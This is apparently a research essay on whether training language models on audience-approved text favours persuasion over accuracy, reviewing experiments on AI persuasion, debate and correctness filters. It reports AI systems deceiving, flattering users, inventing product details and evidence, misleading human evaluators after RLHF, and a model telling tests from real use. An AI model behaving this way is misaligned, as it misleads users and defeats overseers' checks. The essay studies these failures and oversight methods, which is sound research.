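Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. Telling Llama 405B to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, although this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points. The researchers think inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of whatever makes the models persuasive. A model that produces a claim every few seconds may run out of facts it can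 state accurately.

Extra claims seem to explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points of persuasion that the reward model gained. Across the different instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation. The reward model was probably also selecting for something else, such as relevance to the listener's last message.

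If a developer selected examples for changing readers' minds, accuracy itself would count for almost nothing in the score. If the selected examples persuaded mainly by making many claims, accuracy would probably fall.

### Speed, length and champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI can be superhuman at persuasion comes from experiments that did not involve copying a selected set of texts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people in 18,978 typed conversations. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

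The human persuaders included random members of the public and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

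| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect, and none exceeded the AI's average. AI is therefore superhuman at persuading strangers in typed conversations about policy, compared with some of the best persuaders available. The researchers caution that experienced salespeople, politicians, or someone the listener already trusts might do better.

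Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than human fundraisers in a separate experiment, where participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were small, and about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

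Effects on opinion also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The debaters' coaching in effect tested copying in the other direction, with people learning from an AI. They could read the AI's instructions, practice against it, see which of their own conversations had worked and look up what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant, because they couldn't type fast enough to do what the AI did.

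A typical debater took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

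The limits reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. They can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

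The experiment's rules caused part of the humans' disadvantage. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner with prepared paragraphs might have matched more of the AI's output. The experiment also limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Even with those limits, the AI was as persuasive as coached champions and about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. Throughput can explain its lead over the champions, but not how it matched them under the limits. Learning from human writing may well be part of the reason, since all these models are first pretrained on it. But they also went through much more training afterward, and the experiment can't separate the effects.

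The tournament suggests a better way to select demonstrators. Its winners were chosen based on about 13 conversations each, so luck mattered less than it does when a single comment wins a delta. They later moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public, although they also had more practice and better pay. A model trained to copy them might learn more than one trained on individual successes. But even a perfect copy would move opinions by much less than the roughly 13 points that leading models achieve with a simple instruction to provide information.

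A model trained only on popular forum posts would still have the advantage of speed, but the length of its replies and the number of facts in them would depend on its examples. If voters favored short, witty replies, the model would write those and lose much of the AI's advantage over the debaters. A user who asked for long replies full of evidence might get very persuasive ones, but little of their persuasiveness would come from the votes. The model might also make up some of that evidence, and listeners probably wouldn't notice. In the debater experiment, the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

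## What happens to accuracy when an audience chooses the examples

Choosing training text by audience approval could lower accuracy if the texts people like contain more mistakes. Accuracy could also stay flat while the mistakes become harder to spot, which would leave users worse off because they would trust the model more. Or it could rise more slowly than appeal, as it did in the score model when the two were independent. The closest test of this used simulated readers and a model's own drafts instead of human writing.

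### Training on the drafts that readers preferred

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

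For each source, the model wrote two drafts and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the draft most readers chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. They call this rejection fine-tuning. It is filtered imitation in which the model imitates its own drafts. The selection is weak because half the drafts are kept. Both drafts have the same subject and the same readers, so visibility can't affect the result.

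One of the products was a case for a Garmin watch. The original model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague but not demonstrably false. El and Zou also tested text feedback, which adds training to predict the readers' comments on the drafts. The resulting pitch advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone. The simulated readers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalize an invented detail.

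The table gives the results for rejection fine-tuning. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o flagged sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for numbers that were not in the source.

| Task and model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
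|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% | +57% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | +6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% | +22% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% | +139% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | −15% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than this by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second is for Llama with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method (Qwen with text feedback). El and Zou give the same figures in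 the 2026 listing for ICML, a machine learning conference.

The relative changes also make small increases look large. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 pitches to about 15 out of 1,024, and its pitches won no more often than before. If each message counts as an independent observation, only Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 41, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

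### A second audience

GPT-4o-mini simulated the 20 readers, who were characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. To check whether the choice of audience mattered, El and Zou repeated the experiments with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

Both models again won more often in all three tasks after rejection fine-tuning, but the rise in unsupported numbers mostly disappeared. On social media, the share of posts with such numbers fell from 2.7% to 2.4% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 4.4% for Llama. In election statements, the share fell by 12% for Qwen and rose by 2% for Llama. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose slightly for both models, as it had with the first audience. These four increases across the two audiences are better evidence together than any one alone, but each amounts to only a handful of pitches.

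The second experiment also shows that these measurements are noisy. The original Llama's rate of unsupported numbers on social media was 7.8% in the first experiment and 5.9% in the second, although its instructions did not describe the audience. That difference is larger than most of the changes after training.

Noise may also explain part of Qwen's jump from 1.7% to 4.0%. If 2% of drafts contain an invented number, at most about 4% of pairs include one, so even readers who always preferred invented numbers could only double the rate among the winning drafts. But Qwen's rate rose by a factor of 2.4. Training on the winners may have taught the model a broader habit, such as adding specifics, or the starting rate of 1.7% may have been low by chance, since it was 2.7% in the second experiment.

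The most consistent change was in tone. GPT-4o also checked the campaign statements for charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The share of statements containing it rose for both models and with both audiences, by 6% to 25% in relative terms. With the first audience, Qwen's share went from 26.7% to 30.0%. Populist language isn't necessarily inaccurate, but the increase fits the earlier evidence that imitation changes a model's style before it changes much else.

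GPT-4o's checks measured accuracy only roughly. For elections and social media, it looked for numbers that were missing from the source. A correct number that the model writing the message had drawn from elsewhere would count as disinformation, while a false sentence without a number would not. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended or excused deceptive conduct, which doesn't directly test whether the pitch itself was false. People who labeled 20 examples for each check agreed with GPT-4o on 18, but 20 examples are too few to show whether it wrongly flags one message in a hundred.

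El and Zou tested only one of the trained models, Llama trained with text feedback, on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions of 49 products and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with simulated customers. This is some evidence that the simulated customers' preferences resemble those of real people, but the test measured only appeal. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrication more than simulated ones do, because real users can draw on outside knowledge.

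Qwen's social media posts are therefore the clearest example in these experiments of accuracy falling as appeal rises, but accuracy did not fall with the second audience. Llama's social media posts are closer to the third outcome, because they became more appealing and contained fewer unsupported numbers with both audiences. The two gains are measured in different units, so it isn't clear that accuracy rose more slowly than appeal. Accuracy also rose when Llama models copied persuasive dialogues in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but their persuasiveness barely changed.

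### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Reinforcement learning on human approval has produced larger effects. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

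The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models that predicted human judgments, one trained on people's assessments of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how their human evaluators checked programs, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

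People then judged the answers without knowing whether each came from before or after the training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, and for the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
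|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. This is the second outcome, in which accuracy stays flat and errors become harder to spot. In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

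The evaluators were as careful with the trained model as with the original. They still used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on its programs. The model's wrong answers had changed. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterward its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was plausible. Its programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

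### Claims that no longer follow the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of accuracy falling. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for its truth. In the study, a shopping assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. A customer might ask whether a television had 8K resolution, and the table might list that feature as present, absent or unspecified.

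The table below shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

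index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model told the customer the statement was true. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the facts, but had become less committed to reporting them.

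The effect was weaker outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, four misleading habits became 8 to 10% more frequent, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop. These habits included making unsupported claims and saying technically true things that leave out the bad news. Another language model labeled the habits, and human judges often disagreed with one another about what counted.

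The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where the customer was also a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one before seeing whether the purchase had met the customer's needs. Immediate satisfaction therefore determined the reward, and an assistant could increase its reward by promising too much.

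A study with 200 people suggests that the problem extends beyond simulated customers. Participants who used the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction rated it 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation. After learning whether the product met their requirements, they lowered the rating to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. Liang and colleagues trained another assistant on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. People rated that one 3.69 at first and 3.71 later, and the regret rate was 23%. Training on immediate satisfaction thus made the assistant much less accurate but barely more appealing at the end of the conversation. Forum votes are similar to immediate ratings, since most readers vote on an answer before anyone has followed its advice.

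### What carries over to filtered imitation

Part of the weakness in these experiments comes from the audience, so choosing examples by vote has the same problem. If people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one in three minutes, their votes will favor the better-argued answer, whether a developer uses those votes to train a reward model or to choose examples. Chatbot Arena votes are approval scores of this kind.

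Reinforcement learning searches repeatedly and can discover ways to pass inspection that were rare or absent in the training data. Filtered imitation lacks that search. Wen and colleagues started their experiment with imitators, models they had fine-tuned on human arguments and on correct programs. These models made plenty of mistakes, but evaluators caught more of them than they did after reinforcement learning. The models had not been trained on text selected by votes, though, so the comparison doesn't show what a vote filter would have done.

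Liang and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the audience's weakness from that of the search. They trained some assistants by reinforcement learning and others on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected conversations, without scoring any new conversations. They measured how well the customer did on a scale that gives −1 for an item lacking the required feature, 0 for no purchase and 1 for the cheapest suitable item. With Llama 2 7B and simulated customers, the average score was −0.71 after reinforcement learning and −0.51 after training on the fixed collection. Both assistants received nearly perfect satisfaction ratings.

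Removing the search therefore reduced the harm but left most of it. But training on pairs is harsher than filtered imitation, because it also makes the rejected conversations less likely, which can make a model more extreme than any of the preferred ones. Copying only the preferred conversations might do less damage. The small changes El and Zou found suggest this, but their selection was much weaker than a filter that keeps the top 1% of forum posts.

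Human writers also do some of the searching for what wins votes. Regular contributors see which answers do well and write more like them, as Lundblad did on Stack Overflow. People have done this for years on large forums, so the top answers may already include many that pass a quick inspection without being right. But a person can write only a few thousand posts in a lifetime and usually also cares about being right. Voters also know more on some forums than on others. A programmer who runs an answer's code before voting is a better judge than a shopper who hasn't yet tried the product.

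### Flattery in released models

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began rolling the update back on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favor agreeable responses. It thought this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it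 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company went ahead because the users approved. Audience votes had helped to cause the flattery, and the trial users' approval made it harder to notice.

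This account is OpenAI's early assessment, not an experiment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also gives no accuracy figures, so the episode can't be assigned to any of the three outcomes. It does show appeal rising in a way that OpenAI judged bad for users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds a similar problem in the wider research, where the evidence that preference training increases flattery is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes.

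*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the problem is built into this kind of feedback, because reducing a complicated judgment to a choice between two responses loses much of the judgment but keeps simple features such as agreement with the user. On this view, collecting more comparisons can't help, because each one has the same flaw. The argument is plausible for raters who prefer agreement, but raters in the Community Alignment data sometimes preferred responses that corrected the user.

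Developers have also reduced flattery since 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party listing from December 2025, scores the prevalence of flattery at 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported markedly less flattery in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, although excessively discouraging or moralizing replies had become slightly more common. The same report found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use. This had affected its behavior only modestly so far, but the test results may slightly overstate the improvement.

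Developers who train models on users' ratings can combine those ratings with other rewards, such as rewards for correct answers, and can test for flattery directly. A filter that uses only vote totals has no other signal to limit flattery.

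## The same training with a filter for correctness

Suppose a developer replaces the vote threshold with a check that each answer is correct, and changes nothing else. The training penalty still has no term for truth, but models trained this way have become much more competent at mathematics and programming.

### Keeping only the solutions that work

Developers call the method rejection sampling. A model writes several solutions to each problem in a large collection. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and discards the solutions that fail. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. The improved model then tries the problems again and solves some that it couldn't before, and the cycle repeats.

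In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of this method that later work still uses as a baseline. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on that reasoning as if it had never had the hint. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%.

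The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and 70% of those reach the right answer. The table uses invented numbers to show what the filter keeps.

| Type of question | Chance that unsound reasoning gets it right | Share of kept solutions that reason soundly |
|---|---|---|
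| Exact number | 2% | 97% |
| Five options | 20% | 78% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 58% |

Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature produced more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and that models trained on those solutions did worse.

Tests of code can also be too weak. Lundblad's file-size function would probably have passed a thousand random tests. To build stronger tests, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model write candidates for thousands of programming problems. They threw out any test that a correct program failed and chose sets of tests that caught known wrong programs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

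### Copies of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The researchers then had an intermediate version write several solutions to each of many problems and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned smaller open models on the combined set. At this stage, the smaller models learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

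The table compares two of them with R1 and GPT-4o. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces runs programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |
| Copy of R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Copy of R1, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1691 |
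| Same 32-billion model, reinforcement learning instead of copying | 47.0% | 55.0% | not given |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |

The larger copy did far better than GPT-4o, and better than the same starting model trained directly with reinforcement learning. It did not beat R1 when each gave a single answer. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, the copy scored 83.3% on AIME, which was higher than R1's single-answer score but lower than the 86.7% R1 got by the same method.

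The ChatGPT imitators that Gudibande and colleagues tested learned the same way but gained hardly any ability. So the learning method doesn't favor persuasion by itself. Models trained this way pick up whatever patterns recur in their examples, and in R1's checked solutions those include working through a problem in steps and rechecking those steps.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried rewarding R1 with a model that predicted which responses were more helpful, and found that the predicted ratings could rise while R1's performance on Codeforces problems fell. They therefore used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, alongside the checks for correctness. With both rewards, R1's score on a test of how often a judge prefers its responses rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. This was reinforcement learning, and the helpfulness ratings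 came from another language model, so it is only indirect evidence about human votes and imitation, but it suggests that a signal based on approval does less damage when combined with a check for correctness.

### How much the filter explains

Besides being filtered for correctness, R1's solutions are much longer than popular forum posts and include the checking that people often leave out. The mathematical solutions average about 6,100 tokens.

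The STaR experiments partly separate the two influences. Fine-tuning GPT-J on correct answers alone, with no reasoning, gave 60.0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Fine-tuning it on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had reached correct answers without hints, gave 68.8%, even though it trained on only 70% of the questions. On GSM8K the figures were 5.8% and 10.1%. The written reasoning therefore helps even when every training answer is right, and it explains part of the success of R1's copies.

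Another difference is that R1's solutions came from a model, not from people. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning to copy. Models trained to imitate R1 learned abilities that reinforcement learning had found, which they would not have learned by imitating human writing. Repeating the cycle of filtering and training also makes imitation more like reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues show that their procedure approximates a standard reinforcement learning method in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

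Finally, a developer can filter for correctness only in subjects where answers can be checked, and language models may learn those subjects more easily. A fair comparison would train two copies of a model on its own solutions to the same problems, one on the solutions readers liked best and the other on those that passed a check. Neither STaR nor the R1 experiments included a copy trained on the solutions readers liked best. El and Zou trained models on the drafts an audience preferred, but their tasks had no right answers.

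The case for blaming the filter therefore rests partly on the score model, where selecting on accuracy raises appeal only if the two go together. Accuracy and appeal apparently did go together in the STaR experiments. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations of questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained one's, although nobody had selected for appeal. They were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanation to one written by a person. Zelikman and colleagues thought this showed how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not that the model reasoned at a human level.

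A correctness filter doesn't fix overconfidence. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" method that often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers are right. This is unsurprising, because the filter accepts a lucky guess stated with certainty but rejects an honest "I'm not sure."

### Mathematics in 2026

In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the proof spooked many people in the AI industry. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that in August an OpenAI system had produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently. AI is superhuman at proving these particular theorems, compared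 with every mathematician who had tried.

Checkable feedback probably explains much of the improvement in mathematics and coding. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning drove the gains because computers can check solutions in these fields. Audience approval could hardly have produced those gains, since no voter knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis and most readers can't tell a valid proof from a plausible one.

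It isn't possible to say how much of a model's mathematical skill comes from the filter for correctness, because models also learn from a great deal of human mathematics in pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1 on problems with a definite final answer and left out proofs, because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct. To write proofs, a model trained this way would have to carry over its skill at finding answers, unless its developers had a program that could verify proofs step by step.

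Progress has been slower on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When the researchers had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America describes similar findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks may be harder for other reasons, such as vaguer instructions, but these results fit the idea that the available feedback largely determines which abilities improve.

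In experiments published in 2026, AI outperformed champion debaters in typed conversations, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the same year. The forecast that superhuman mathematics would come well before superhuman persuasion therefore looks no better than the opposite one. Altman's forecast compared persuasion with general intelligence, and it has held up so far if general intelligence includes the judgment that METR found lacking. But the order can vary with the training data. A model trained only on popular posts would probably become more appealing before it became more competent, even in mathematics, while one trained only on checked solutions would probably become more competent first.

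### Subjects without a quick check

No program can test whether a tariff is wise, a military strategy will work, or a theory of ethics is true. A developer who wants something better than votes in these subjects needs a substitute for such a test.

One option is to let experts choose the examples. They notice mistakes that other readers miss, so accuracy affects their choices more, and the reviewers who rejected the AI agents' papers evidently weren't won over by how the papers read. However, filtering only works if the model produces enough good examples. STaR failed with GPT-2 because the model couldn't solve enough problems to get started, and a developer who kept only the AI-designed tests that METR found useful would have had nothing to train on. Experts' own work could supply the examples at first. Philosophy poses a more fundamental problem because experts disagree and nothing ever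 settles who is right, so selecting for their approval yields arguments that they find convincing but that may not be correct.

Another option is to wait and see what happens. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant became much more honest when its ratings came after the customer learned how the purchase had turned out. But a policy may take ten years to show results, and even then nobody knows what would have happened without it. The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research* suggests avoiding the wait by training a model only on text written up to 2020 and asking it to forecast events or make discoveries from the years since, so that its answers can be checked immediately. A single yes-or-no forecast is a weak filter, as the table of lucky answers showed, so a developer would need to judge a way of reasoning by its record over many forecasts. The method also can't cover policies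 that nobody has tried.

A developer could instead compare only answers that match in style. Chatbot Arena's rankings have a setting that adjusts for length, formatting and tone. DeepSeek's researchers trained their helpfulness reward on preferred and rejected responses of similar length and still found that R1 could exploit it, so matching length alone isn't enough. Matching every visible feature would make appeal count for less, but it wouldn't help voters see mistakes. Most readers shown two equally polished replies about the refrigerator would have to guess which one had the misplaced zero.

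### Debate

In a debate, an opponent helps the audience find mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, each writing at most 150 words per round. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, and the judge could question the model. The answer it argued for was wrong half the time.

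| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive. For each argument, a model wrote several versions, and a second model, which had not seen the story, picked the one a judge would probably find most convincing. Although nothing in this process rewarded truth, an AI judge chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive. When the researchers did the same to the lone advisers, the judge's accuracy fell.

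Selecting for persuasiveness had opposite effects on accuracy, depending on whether anyone argued back. In debate, the side with the right answer gained more from the selection, presumably because the story contained better evidence for that answer. With a single adviser, selection helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models started out good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the misleading arguments.

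The verified quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right. Their debaters differed from the judges only in having read the text, while a future model might reason in ways that a judge can't follow.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes early studies on the same reading test in which short debates did not significantly help judges, and a later one in which debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In its own experiments, using debate during reinforcement learning raised the models' peak accuracy and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. But it also cites a study of math problems in which the model's answers improved while its critic learned to persuade the judge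 with spurious objections.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for some of the failures, based on programming and logic tasks. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just accepting them. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

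The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports five experiments in which 507 participants judged questions about scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Debate helped them correct their mistakes. Hearing from a single expert did not. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Weaker AI judges did not benefit from debate, unlike those in Khan and colleagues' experiments, so a developer can't assume that cheap automated judges will be good enough.

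Truth has less of an advantage when only one side argues. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false answers in conversation. The true answers were more persuasive only to people who were already confident of the right answer, and people who were unsure found the false ones just as persuasive. Truth's advantage was smaller for language models than for human persuaders, and the paper suggests that it may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

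A step from debate could be added to a vote filter with fairly little work. A model would write the best criticism it could of each popular forum answer, and readers would vote again after seeing it. A reader told that the refrigerator answer had a misplaced zero could check the figure in a minute. But if readers didn't check the criticisms, the filter would start to select for answers that are hard to attack.

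Debate's usefulness for policy and philosophy is less clear. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules for debate with mathematical guarantees that hold even in the worst case, but notes that many tasks are subjective or loosely defined, so people still have to verify the output. Debaters arguing about a tariff can at least quote trade figures, but in ethics a judge can learn from a genuine quotation what Kant wrote and still not know whether he was right.

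### Whether truth-seeking carries over

*Training AI to do alignment research* argues that developers might not need a check in every subject if good habits learned in one carry over to others. Developers would grade how a model responds to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. They would use questions on which graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment, rather than ones like whether to legalize guns. The post compares graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. Graders wouldn't need to know the answers, only to recognize a sensible way of looking for them.

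It also suggests a baseline that uses filtered imitation. Developers would train models to copy the most reasonable people of every ideology, then have the copies research and debate a question for a long time. If the copies were faithful, trusting them would be at least as good as trusting the people they copy. This filter requires judging how someone reasons. Such judgments are harder to collect than votes but depend less on whether readers liked the conclusion.

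The main objection, which the post itself raises, is that a model trained this way could learn to make its reasoning "appear reasonable to humans" instead of learning to seek the truth. The two habits earn the same grades only as long as graders catch every mistake. For instance, a model might know a great deal about the minimum wage and still tell politicians whatever suits the ideology of the day. One commenter adds that the danger is subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work. Another argues that a model could work out which questions its graders already know how to evaluate, and that hiding this from it might mean withholding so much knowledge that it became much less useful for research. The post responds that its argument applies only to models that mostly try to do their jobs, which developers would have to establish separately.

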